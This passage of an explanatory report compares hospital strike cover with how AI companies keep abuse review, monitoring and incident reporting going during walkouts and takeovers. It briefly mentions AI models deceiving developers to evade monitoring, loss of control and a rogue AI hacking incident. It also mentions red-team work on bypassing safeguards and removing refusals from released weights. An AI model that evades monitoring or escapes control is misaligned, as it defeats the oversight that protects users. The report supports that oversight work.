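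Garner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a major emergency department in north-west England, which had 61 strike days. Patients who needed a bed spent a median of 13 hours in the department on strike days, compared with about 18 hours over the whole study. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that a patient waiting for a bed was 12% more likely to get one at any given moment during a residents' strike and 28% more likely during a consultants' strike. The wait to see a clinician hardly changed, at a median of 2 hours 27 minutes either way.

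Garner and colleagues suggest, based on waiting times, that postponing planned care freed beds for emergency patients. Wyatt and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured bed use, at 20 hospitals. They found that the cuts to planned care didn't explain the shorter stays, but that having fewer emergency patients in the wards explained part of the effect, and about half of it during consultants' strikes. Discharging patients before the strikes may therefore have mattered more than cancelling operations.

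Shorter waits are good for patients, but they don't prove that care was safe, because a rushed doctor might also shorten waits by sending someone home too early. Both studies end before NHS England changed its policy in July 2025. Hospitals postponed far more planned care during those earlier strikes, so the results may not apply to a strike in which consultants cover for residents and do 95% of their usual planned work.

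Direct evidence on deaths in recent English strikes is harder to interpret. Full Fact's *Official death data doesn’t tell us whether junior doctors’ strikes cost lives* criticized a newspaper for linking the 2023 strikes to national death figures, because deaths can rise in a strike week for many other reasons.

Stoye and Warner (2023) used a better design to study an earlier strike, in 2016. They compared hospitals that relied heavily on junior doctors, as residents were then called, with hospitals that relied on them less. The more exposed hospitals cut more planned care, but average deaths and readmissions among their emergency patients didn't change. Black emergency patients, however, were more likely to be readmitted, which shows that an average can hide harm to a smaller group. The IFS, a British economic research institute, warns against applying the 2016 result to later strikes, since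 waiting lists are longer now and colleagues may tire of covering.

### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation is that outcomes depend on who strikes and who replaces them. When residents strike, their replacements are usually more experienced and already know the hospital. During a strike at a Barcelona hospital in 1999, senior doctors staffed the emergency department in place of residents. They ordered fewer tests and patients left sooner, with no significant change in deaths or readmissions. Nurses have no comparable group above them. Their replacements may be fully qualified but not know where the equipment is, which doctor to call or how a patient looked yesterday.

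The length of a strike probably matters too, because a consultant can take on night shifts for a week but not for months, although Essex and colleagues found no significant effect of length. Half of the New York strikes lasted 19 days or more, while the April 2026 strike in England lasted six days.

Some of the apparent differences in death rates during strikes come from changes in who is in the hospital. In an invented example, a hospital normally admits 400 emergency patients, of whom 4% die, and 600 planned patients, of whom 0.5% die. Its overall death rate is 1.9%. If it postpones half of the planned cases, the rate rises to 2.5%, although no patient's risk has changed. The rate can instead fall if the sickest patients go to another hospital or stay at home.

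Death counts can be misleading when fewer patients come to a hospital during a strike. During a 2014 strike in Mombasa, Kenya, deaths at the main hospital fell by 37.5%, but attendance fell by 67.2%, so deaths per patient almost doubled. This increase doesn't show that care got worse, because the people who still came may have been much sicker than usual. Gruber and Kleiner checked their patients' age and illness, which is a major reason to trust their result more than a plain comparison of death rates.

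### What cover depends on

Hospitals coped best during strikes when the remaining staff knew the hospital and had less other work. Arranging this depends partly on advance warning and partly on cooperation between people in dispute.

| What helps | Why notice matters | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing planned care | Patients need to know, and staff need time to free beds | Mainly the employer's |
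| Senior staff covering for juniors | Managers have to rewrite rotas | The senior staff's |
| Agency replacements | Agencies have to find people, and hospitals have to brief them | The agency's, but not the strikers' |
| A proper handover when the strike begins | It matters little | The strikers' |
| Strikers returning in an emergency | The two sides have to agree the rules beforehand | The union's and the employer's |

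Advance notice of a strike isn't enough by itself to keep patients safe. The law required ten days' warning throughout the period that Gruber and Kleiner studied, and patients still died at a higher rate during strikes. A hospital can hire replacement nurses in ten days, but it can't also teach them how the hospital works in that time.

Cooperation between employers and strikers also has limits, because much of the cover comes from people outside the dispute. In England, consultants kept emergency departments running during resident doctors' strikes, but they were free to refuse extra shifts or to strike themselves. A plan that relies on one group to replace another, whether doctors or the staff who supervise an AI model, should therefore also cover the absence of both.

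## Cutting an AI service back to what remaining staff can supervise

During a strike, English hospitals postpone routine operations so that beds and senior doctors are free for patients who can't wait. An AI company that has lost many of its safety staff could similarly switch off parts of its service and move people to the rest, keeping only what they can supervise safely. No AI company appears to have published such a plan, so the example below is based on hospital practice and past incidents.

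### What to switch off first

The company should first withdraw functions that could do a lot of harm or need a lot of supervision, and that honest users can easily do without for a week.

| Function | Why it is hard to supervise with few staff | Cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Launches and model updates | They bring new kinds of flags and occupy the people who test them | Users wait for something they don't yet have |
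| New sign-ups | New accounts have no history, and banned users may return through them | Newcomers go elsewhere |
| High-risk tools, such as editing photos of real people | They can produce harmful material faster than anyone can review it | Honest users lose one feature |
| Long-running agents | They can keep acting for hours after an alert that nobody has read | Businesses lose automated work, perhaps halfway through a task |
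| Whole models | Reviewers have to watch for every kind of misuse at once | Every product built on the model stops |

Withdrawing whole models is the last step because it hurts the most people, not because the models are the least dangerous part of the service. If a model is giving someone real help with a biological weapon, the company should skip the earlier steps and withdraw the model.

The closest thing to a real test of this method came in January 2026, when X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. This reduced the number of images without any new reviewers.

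Some functions need a careful shutdown. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping it suddenly could leave some records in neither. The company could refuse new tasks, let current ones reach a safe stopping point, and end any still running after an hour. Staff should still stop an agent at once if it is doing something dangerous.

### Why a change freeze helps, and why it has to end

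During a change freeze, engineers release nothing new. All four OpenAI outages described earlier began with a change or with maintenance, and so did Twitter's in March 2023. A team that has just lost people will struggle to fix such failures, so it makes sense to risk fewer of them. A freeze also prevents a new model from suddenly sending thousands more harmless conversations to the reviewers. The people who would have tested that model can review flags instead.

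Abusers and attackers keep looking for weaknesses during a freeze. Staff still have to fix security flaws, update classifiers and renew certificates.

Changes also pile up during a freeze. Suppose engineers normally release five changes a day and each has a 1% chance of causing a fault. After a 20-day freeze, 100 changes are waiting. If engineers release them all at once, the chance of at least one fault is 63%, and any of the 100 could be the cause. Releasing five a day would produce as many faults on average, but engineers would have only five changes to check when a fault appeared.

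A freeze on changes needs exceptions for security fixes, certificate renewals, repairs to safety checks and reversals of earlier changes. Product teams will be tempted to describe ordinary features as security fixes, so the incident commander should approve exceptions. Even a better classifier may send more flags to the same reviewers. If the company still can't release changes safely after a few weeks, it probably has too few people for a service of that size.

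### Matching flags to reviewers

In the invented example from earlier, a company cuts its team from 50 reviewers to 35. The remaining 35 can clear 7,700 flags a day, but the service produces 10,000. The company has to cut flags by 23%, add 11 reviewers who work at the usual rate, or accept a queue that grows by 2,300 a day.

A 23% cut in flags would leave no spare capacity. The full team used 91% of its capacity, so it could catch up after a bad day. To give 35 reviewers the same margin, the company has to cut flags by 30%, the same percentage as the staff cut, to 7,000.

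Raising the classifier's threshold could do this within minutes, but it would only hide cases. The company has to reduce the activity that produces the flags instead. Suppose the flags come from the following sources, with each flag counted once.

| Source | Flags a day |
|---|---|
| Accounts less than a week old | 1,500 |
| Editing photos of real people | 900 |
| Long-running agents | 600 |
| Everything else | 7,000 |

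Withdrawing the photo editor and the agents works almost immediately. Closing sign-ups takes a week to have its full effect, because the accounts people opened in the past few days still exist. If flags from those accounts fall steadily to zero over the week, the service averages about 7,750 flags a day, and the reviewers only just keep pace. After that, they reduce the backlog by 700 flags a day.

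Waiting to cut the service back makes the recovery much longer. If the company cuts back after five days and flags fall to 7,000 a day, the backlog is 11,500 and takes about 16 days to clear. If it waits 30 days, clearing the backlog takes more than three months.

These figures are simplified. Checking an agent that worked through the night takes much longer than checking a short chat, so a real plan should count reviewers' hours, not flags. Some abuse would also continue by other means. For example, a banned user who can't open a new account may buy an old one.

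### A plan with three staffing levels

The plan below continues the example. It assumes that during a change freeze, five people who normally test new models can review flags instead, at the usual rate.

| Level | Trigger | What the company withdraws | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 46 reviewers or fewer, or an on-call shift with no secondary | Launches, model updates and experiments | The incident commander on duty |
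| Restricted | 40 reviewers or fewer, or an urgent flag unread for an hour | New sign-ups, editing photos of real people, and long-running agents | The incident commander on duty; a deputy must renew the decision within 12 hours |
| Minimum | 26 reviewers or fewer, or nobody on duty who can contain a severe case | Free accounts, all other agents and the most capable model | The first executive who answers from a fixed list, or the incident commander if nobody answers within 30 minutes |

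With 46 reviewers, the team can clear only 120 more flags a day than it receives. With the five testers helping, it can keep up with as few as 41 reviewers, so the company has to withdraw functions when only 40 remain. That reduces flags to 7,000 a day, which 27 reviewers and the five testers can just handle. If free accounts produce half of the remaining flags, closing them leaves 3,500 a day, which 16 people can handle. With fewer people, the company would have to withdraw more models or close the service.

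Fixed triggers matter because each withdrawal costs money, and a manager can always find a reason to wait another day. Each level also has a trigger based on delay or missing cover, because headcount alone can mislead. For example, forty reviewers may be enough in total, but none of those working at 3 a.m. may have permission to ban a user.

The company also needs a rule for returning to normal. It could restore one function at a time, the most dangerous last, each after staff have had spare capacity for three days. If it restored everything as soon as the queue was empty, the queue would start growing again.

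A company that withdraws its most capable model usually offers an older one instead. That is safe only if the older model's classifiers still work, so the company has to maintain and test them before it needs them.

### How an AI company differs from a hospital

An AI company can turn people away more safely than a hospital can, because closing a sign-up page rarely puts anyone in danger the way closing an emergency department does. In that respect, the company has less excuse for running a service it can't supervise.

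However, some customers may depend on a model for work that can't stop, such as checking for dangerous drug interactions or spotting bank fraud. Switching it off could harm patients or account holders who don't know that the AI company exists. The company could ask customers in advance which uses are critical and keep those running longest. Every customer has a reason to call its use critical, so the company should also ask what each one does during an ordinary outage. A customer with no backup plan is already at risk, because AI services sometimes fail for hours.

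Accounts on the critical list still need supervision, because an important customer isn't necessarily a safe one. The hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 claimed to work for legitimate security firms.

An AI company may also get less warning of a walkout than a hospital's ten days. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reports that in Germany the union announces a strike, but workers don't have to tell their employer they will take part. A manager may know the date but not how many reviewers will turn up. A minimum service plan therefore has to take effect within hours.

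Replacements are also harder to find. Agencies can send licensed nurses to hospitals, but moderators from an outsourcing firm would first have to learn the AI company's rules and tools and get access to its cases.

Contracts can further shrink the pool of trained people. Covalen is a Dublin firm that moderates content and does AI training work for Meta. Its workers can't take a job on another Meta account for six months after a layoff, according to WIRED's *‘We’re Just Getting the Crumbs Here’*. Meta calls this "cooldown period" an industry standard. If another Meta contractor urgently needed reviewers, the rule would exclude the people who needed the least training.

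### Walkouts by moderators and AI workers

The best-documented recent walkout by people who review harmful content was at TikTok in Berlin in 2025. The company planned to close its trust and safety team there and give the work to AI and outside contractors. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) lists 150 jobs at risk in that team and 15 in the live video division, out of 400 in Berlin. The team covered the German-speaking market, which has about 32 million active users according to the union ver.di.

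Staff first went on strike for one day on 23 July, according to a ver.di statement in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025). The European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* reports that they held four more one-day strikes and then began a four-day strike on 23 September.

Ver.di says that moderators reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, or one every 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift. If all 150 had stopped work, TikTok would have lost at most 150,000 reviews a day. There seems to be no public data on how many took part, how TikTok covered their work, or whether more harmful videos stayed online. The strikes are good evidence that moderators will walk out, but not of how much a walkout endangers users.

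The two sides also disagreed about whether AI could do the job. Moderators complained to the union that TikTok's automated system had marked Pride flags as harmful and missed real violations. TikTok said that AI removed harmful videos faster and spared staff from watching some of them. Both could be right, since a fast system can still make mistakes that a German-speaking moderator would catch. Error rates for the AI and the moderators on the same videos would help settle the question, but neither side offered any.

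The strikes didn't save the jobs. TikTok sent out termination letters, and an arbitration committee set a minimum payment of €17,000, according to Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*. Ver.di ended its campaign without the agreement it had sought, which would have included a 12-month notice period and severance of up to three years' pay. The strikers had little leverage because TikTok had already decided it didn't want them to do this work. Striking was also risky. After the first strike, TikTok warned staff that they had to ask for leave, and the European Federation of Journalists says the company dismissed a union representative for taking part.

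The dispute at Covalen is closer to AI safety. RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* (2026) reports that the firm announced around 720 potential redundancies in April 2026. Most of the affected workers, according to WIRED, check the output of Meta's AI models for illicit content and write prompts meant to get past the models' safeguards. One worker said staff once had to spend days pretending to be suicidal or to be pedophiles.

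Covalen workers struck in January over union recognition and working conditions. They struck again on three Fridays in May, and RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins* listed the later dates in advance. More than 300 of the firm's workers belonged to the union, according to The Journal, and Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) puts its Dublin workforce at about 2,000, so most of the staff could probably have kept working. Meta said the protesters weren't its employees and that staffing was up to Covalen.

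Losing a day of safeguard testing is less urgent than leaving a live threat unread, because it delays the discovery of weaknesses and a company can make up for that by postponing any release that depends on the tests. However, some Covalen workers moderate content, and at least one moderator whose own job was safe joined the strike to support colleagues.

There appears to be no public record of a strike by safety staff employed directly by a leading AI developer. Organized action looks most likely at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In May 2026, staff there who belong to a British union voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions applied for a formal ballot on 12 November, after unsuccessful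 meetings with the company. The company says it has acted in good faith.

The DeepMind dispute is largely about military uses of AI. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the vote would cover 1,200 people in London and that organizers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. If researchers went on strike, development would slow much as it does in a change freeze. Users would be in more danger if the people who maintain classifiers or answer urgent alerts joined them.

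### Should safety staff be exempt from a walkout?

When abuse reviewers walk out, some of the people most at risk have nothing to do with the dispute, such as someone a user is threatening or a child whose photograph a user is altering. They may never have used the service, so they can't protect themselves by leaving it. This is a strong reason for at least some safety staff to stay at work.

But exempting all of them could make a strike almost meaningless. In Berlin, 150 of the 165 threatened jobs were in trust and safety, so hardly anyone would have been left to strike. Management could also keep cutting the team and expect the remaining reviewers to work nights, knowing that their conscience would never let them leave a threat of violence unread. The company also has a duty to users, and unlike its reviewers, it can switch off a function that nobody is supervising.

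Safety staff may also have ethical reasons to strike. Someone who believes the company is about to release a dangerous model might feel that staying at work helps the release happen. But leaving existing models unmonitored could hurt users without stopping the release. Refusing to work on the release would be a safer way to object.

A better arrangement would exempt a small emergency crew from the strike. In the example, 500 of the 10,000 daily flags are urgent. Five reviewers working in shifts could keep one seat filled around the clock and read 660 flags a day. Urgent cases probably take longer than average, so two seats and ten reviewers would be safer. The other 40 reviewers could strike. The crew would also need an engineer who can restore a classifier and someone with authority to call the police.

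A crew of this size can't supervise the full service, and it might never see urgent cases that the software had marked as routine, so the company would have to cut back too. Even at the minimum level, the service produces 3,500 flags a day, and two seats can clear only 1,320. The company would have to find about ten managers or other non-strikers to review the rest, or withdraw more functions.

This would preserve much of the strikers' bargaining power. The company would lose new customers, free users and agent work every day of the strike, even with someone still reading the urgent flags. It might therefore be tempted to keep everything running and leave the crew to cope. The strikers could respond as the British Medical Association's approach to derogations suggests, by refusing help while the company continues non-emergency work. But withdrawing the crew would mainly hurt people in danger.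 It might be better to make the company pay the strikers for each day that it keeps a function running in breach of the agreement.

An agreement like this usually needs a union, and few AI workers have one. Google DeepMind had no recognized union in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that the largest unions of American tech workers are at *The New York Times*, with over 700 members, and the University of California, with around 2,100. Without a union, a safety team could still agree among its members who would stay on call during a walkout. But if management promises nothing in return, it can rely on those staff and keep the whole service running.

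## What must be handed over when ownership changes

Strikers usually come back to the same jobs and logins, but after a sale, the people who monitored the model may work for one company while their accounts, contracts and records stay with another. Buyers' lawyers list what their client is getting, such as patents, trademarks and staff. They can easily leave out things that safety monitoring depends on but that have almost no resale value, such as a phone number for urgent alerts.

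### What the new owner needs on the first day

No AI company appears to have published a handover list for safety work. The entries below are inferences from what detection, review and reporting require.

| What the new owner needs | How it goes missing | What the sale contract can require |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts and encryption keys | The accounts are in the seller's name, or a departing engineer holds the only key | A full list before the sale, and a test in which the buyer's staff restore a classifier |
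| Alert routing | Alerts go to phones and mailboxes that the seller closes | Both companies receive every urgent alert for at least 30 days |
| Moderation contractors | Their contract covers only the seller, or ends when the owner changes | The contractor's written consent, and no cancellation for six months |
| User logs and the right to use them | The seller deletes them, or its privacy promises bar the buyer from reading them | A legal basis for each kind of log, and no deletion of evidence in open cases |
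| Lists of banned accounts | The buyer moves users to a new login system without the list | Transfer of the list, with reasons for each ban, before any users move |
| Open investigations | The investigator leaves and the files stay on the seller's system | A named new owner for each case, and paid time with the previous one |
| Contacts at police forces and regulators | Urgent requests reach an address that nobody reads | A joint notice to each authority, and a year of forwarding |

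The decryption keys are the most urgent item, because encrypted logs are useless without them. The logs cause the most legal trouble. Many privacy policies let a company pass user data to a buyer, but European data protection law generally limits the buyer to purposes compatible with the one the data was collected for. For example, the buyer may be allowed to read old chats to recognize a returning stalker, but not to train a new model on them.

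The seller can share a ban list without handing over names. It runs each banned email address and phone number through a hash, a calculation that turns text into a fixed-length code. The buyer does the same with each new sign-up and looks for matches. Phone numbers need extra protection because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tries a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds. The seller therefore adds a secret key to the calculation. The buyer's sign-up system needs the same key to find matches, but few people should have access to it.

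Case files may contain child sexual abuse material, and copying it to another company could be a crime. Well before the sale, lawyers should settle how to handle it.

### Keeping services and responders in place

The parties to a sale usually commit themselves at signing, and the business changes hands at closing, which may be months later. In between, the seller still runs the service but has little reason to replace reviewers who leave. The contract can require the seller to keep a minimum number on duty and to tell the buyer if it falls short. Competition law limits how far a buyer can direct a rival before closing, so the buyer can't simply send in its own team. It could watch the seller's staff handle a harmless test case, as long as it sees no real user data.

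Under a transition services agreement, the seller keeps providing certain services for a fee after closing. These agreements often cover payroll and email. For an AI company, they should also cover the review queue and the on-call rota, and they should set response times, because a promise of "reasonable support" doesn't commit the seller to responding quickly to an incident at night. New on-call engineers can need up to nine months of preparation, so a 90-day agreement could end before any of the buyer's people are ready.

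The buyer can also pay responders a bonus to stay, perhaps half after six months and half once a successor has handled a drill alone. The buyer should still owe the bonus if it dismisses a responder who is not at fault. Otherwise, it could avoid paying by dismissing the responder a day before the bonus is due.

The buyer and seller can waive any of these terms. Users aren't parties to the contract, and both companies may want to close quickly. Holding back part of the price until the tests succeed gives the seller a reason to care, but someone on the buyer's side has to ask for it.

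### Four kinds of deal

How much is lost depends on the legal form of the deal. In a full acquisition, the buyer often buys the company's shares. The company continues to exist, so it keeps most of its contracts and accounts, though some contracts let the supplier leave when the owner changes. In a merger, contracts usually carry over, but managers then start combining systems and cutting duplicate jobs.

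Sometimes a larger company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the startup. The startup keeps the product, its users and the legal duties, but has just lost some of its most knowledgeable people. In an insolvency, a buyer can pick the assets it wants and leave many obligations behind. The failing company can also drop contracts it no longer wants, including those with moderators.

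### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, less than three weeks after xAI introduced its second set of restrictions on Grok's image editing. Musk controlled both companies, according to SpaceX's stock market prospectus, so he kept the final say over Grok.

The people below him did change. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure eight days after the deal. Half of the 12 founders had left by then. Musk said the reorganization had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people" but didn't say who had left voluntarily, according to *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026). He also said xAI was "hiring aggressively". In March he wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

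*SpaceX-xAI Merger*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that Michael Nicolls, a vice-president at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became xAI's president. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). There seems to be no public statement of who took over Ba's safety duties, how many reviewers stayed, or whether anyone rerouted the alerts.

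SpaceX took over xAI's employee stock plans, which gave staff with unvested shares a reason to stay. But SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. Its complaint was about the value of xAI's assets, not safety. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes that the group owns no SpaceX stock and had criticized the company before.

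SpaceX also inherited open investigations. Law360 (2026) reported that California's attorney general was already demanding that xAI stop the creation and distribution of sexualized deepfakes when the companies announced the deal. Ireland's data protection regulator opened a large inquiry into Grok the same month. SpaceX told investors that regulators and law enforcement in several countries were looking into the images. It warned that it could lose access to some markets, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026).

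A new owner may have to answer regulators after everyone who knows what the company already told them has left. xAI's general counsel left in the year before the merger, but there is no public information on whether that hampered its replies. SpaceX warned investors that integrating a business could lead key staff to leave and expose its systems to unauthorized access, but companies routinely list such risks, so the warning isn't evidence that either happened.

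### Character.AI after the Google deal

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and many of its users have been children. In August 2024 Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed its technology. Google paid $2.7 billion, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026). In March 2024 Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi.

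About 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, all from the research team, went to Google with the founders, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. That left about 100 people to run the product. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive.

Character.AI said it would put more resources into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and might use other companies' models, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. Post-training can make a chatbot safer, but the company presented the change as a way to improve its products. Reports of the deal don't appear to say who would review flagged chats or retrain the classifiers. That October, however, the company said it had recently hired heads of trust and safety and of content policy.

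Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company later faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The lawsuits aren't good evidence that the Google deal weakened the company's safety work, because the best-known case concerns a boy who died in February 2024, five months before the deal.

### Windsurf

Windsurf makes a coding tool that had hundreds of thousands of daily users in July 2025. OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion, but the deal collapsed. On 11 July, news broke that Windsurf's chief executive and others were joining Google, which paid $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Three days later Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, announced it was buying what remained. Latham & Watkins (2025),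 Cognition's law firm, says the purchase included Windsurf's product, brand, intellectual property, business and people.

Jeff Wang, who had been Windsurf's head of business, ran the company over that weekend. He told staff in *The Next Chapter*, "Last week, we lost our founders and our research team." In the same note, he assured customers that they "will remain in steady hands" but did not mention safety monitoring or abuse, although people can misuse a coding tool to write malware. Cognition said the Windsurf team would keep working as before "in the immediate term", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

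That lasted about three weeks. Cognition then laid off 30 people, according to Storyboard18's *After acquisition, Cognition hits reset at Windsurf with layoffs and buyout offers* (2025). Mascarenhas and Huang report in *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff* that the company offered the remaining 200 or so employees nine months' salary to leave. Those who stayed could expect 80-hour weeks. Wang told Axios he thought "the vast majority" would stay.

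Even so, a buyout offered to every employee can leave a small team understaffed. If each member of an eight-person on-call rota has a 20% chance of accepting, there is an 83% chance of losing at least one, which would put the team below Google's minimum of eight for a single site. A buyer could exclude responders from the offer until it has trained their successors, although the responders would reasonably expect to be paid for waiting.

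Windsurf's staff also received equity with faster vesting as part of the sale. This was fair to people whose founders had just left, but it paid them for past work and gave them less reason to stay.

Some of Windsurf's features ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Before any sale took place, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access after reports in the spring that OpenAI wanted to buy the company. Cognition said full access would return after it bought Windsurf. No public account suggests that the cut affected abuse detection. But a company whose classifiers run on a rival's model could lose them because of a rumour, and a sale contract signed months later would not help. It needs a notice period in its agreement with the supplier, or a second model that it has already tested.

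### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer. He started in early October and took much of the technical team with him, according to Siegler. On 12 October, when its new chief executive had been in the job for less than a month, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million.

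Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the statement reserved their right to object but wasn't yet an objection. The states said the service had more than 20 million monthly users.

On 16 November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC signed a $10 million deal for much of what was left of Character.AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale depends on a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred without their further consent, and that its privacy promises end at closing. By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to stop the sale of the chat histories, which include children's conversations about suicide and self-harm (IBTimes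 UK, *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, 2026). The buyer, which Dent (2026) calls a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, doesn't seem to have disclosed who would review flagged chats, or whether it employs anyone who could.

Keeping one safety analyst on duty around the clock takes five people, who would cost about $1 million a year at the pay in OpenAI's advert for the job. That is a tenth of the purchase price, and one analyst at a time is very little for 20 million users. A transition services agreement wouldn't help much either, because the seller has hardly anyone left to provide the services. Money set aside from the sale could pay a few former staff or an outside firm to supervise the service or shut it down safely.

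The states have good reasons to object to selling children's chats, but deleting every record would destroy evidence for the lawsuits and make banned users harder to recognize. A narrower order could send the ban list to the buyer and leave the evidence with an independent custodian. The rest could be deleted once no court or investigator needs it. US bankruptcy law gives judges some room to do this. When a sale would break a company's privacy promises, the court can approve it only after a privacy ombudsman has been appointed and a hearing held. Outsiders rarely get a chance to speak before an ordinary takeover closes.

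### When a takeover is an improvement

A takeover can also make a weak safety team stronger. A startup with three responders can't cover nights, while a large owner may already have teams in several time zones, tested emergency access and lawyers who deal with the police every week. It may also have better classifiers and records of abusers the startup has never seen.

xAI, with its tiny safety team, had plenty to gain. SpaceX's AI business spent $7.7 billion on equipment and other capital projects in the first quarter of 2026 alone. A thousandth of that would pay nearly 40 analysts for a year at OpenAI's advertised rate, so money was hardly the obstacle. In September SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with safety upgrades, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. But an upgraded model doesn't show that more people are watching it,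 and the safety team has reportedly shrunk since the end of 2025, so the evidence for improvement is weak so far.

Buyers also tend to cut jobs that both companies have. Wang said that Cognition and Windsurf fitted together partly because their teams "didn't really overlap". Safety teams are likely to overlap, because most AI companies have one. The acquired team can look redundant long before the buyer's staff understand the startup's product. A sensible buyer would keep both teams working until its own staff can handle the startup's test cases, then decide how many jobs it needs.

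### Why no owner can monitor released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines. Their prompts never reach the developer, so it can't read logs, suspend accounts or screen requests with a classifier. The developer can publish a safety filter with the model, but users can leave it out. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

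A new owner gains no control over copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded. This was true of SpaceX when it bought xAI, which had published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. The owner can keep future weights private or release them under stricter terms, but it usually can't withdraw permission the company has already given. Companies that host an open model for others can still monitor their own customers.

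A failing company might want to publish its model's weights so that devoted users can keep their chatbot. If the model could do serious harm, publishing the weights would make it impossible to supervise, because nobody can take the files back. A leak during a handover would have the same effect. The contract should therefore require the seller to list every copy of the unreleased weights, delete those it no longer needs, and let the buyer verify this.

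## Legal deadlines, company commitments and outside help

An AI company that loses its safety staff or changes hands must still report serious incidents to the authorities. The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois has also passed a law covering incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

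### What companies must report, and when

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
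| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California entries are based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York entries are based on the amendment published by the New York State Senate. The governor signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

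"Critical safety incident" has a narrow definition. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

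Most of the incidents described in earlier sections would probably fall outside this definition. The Tumbler Ridge killings were far below the threshold of 50 people, and Grok's sexualized images don't fit any of the categories. The state said that even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The 24-hour rule has the same gap, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Neither state law requires a reviewer who reads a credible threat to kill one person to call the police. A federal law requires American providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it.

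The EU definition is much broader. A single death can count, and so can serious harm to someone's health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act itself only requires companies to report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

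The EU fines are also far larger. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that had lost half its legal team would have good reason to finish the European report first.

### How a staff shortage can postpone the deadline

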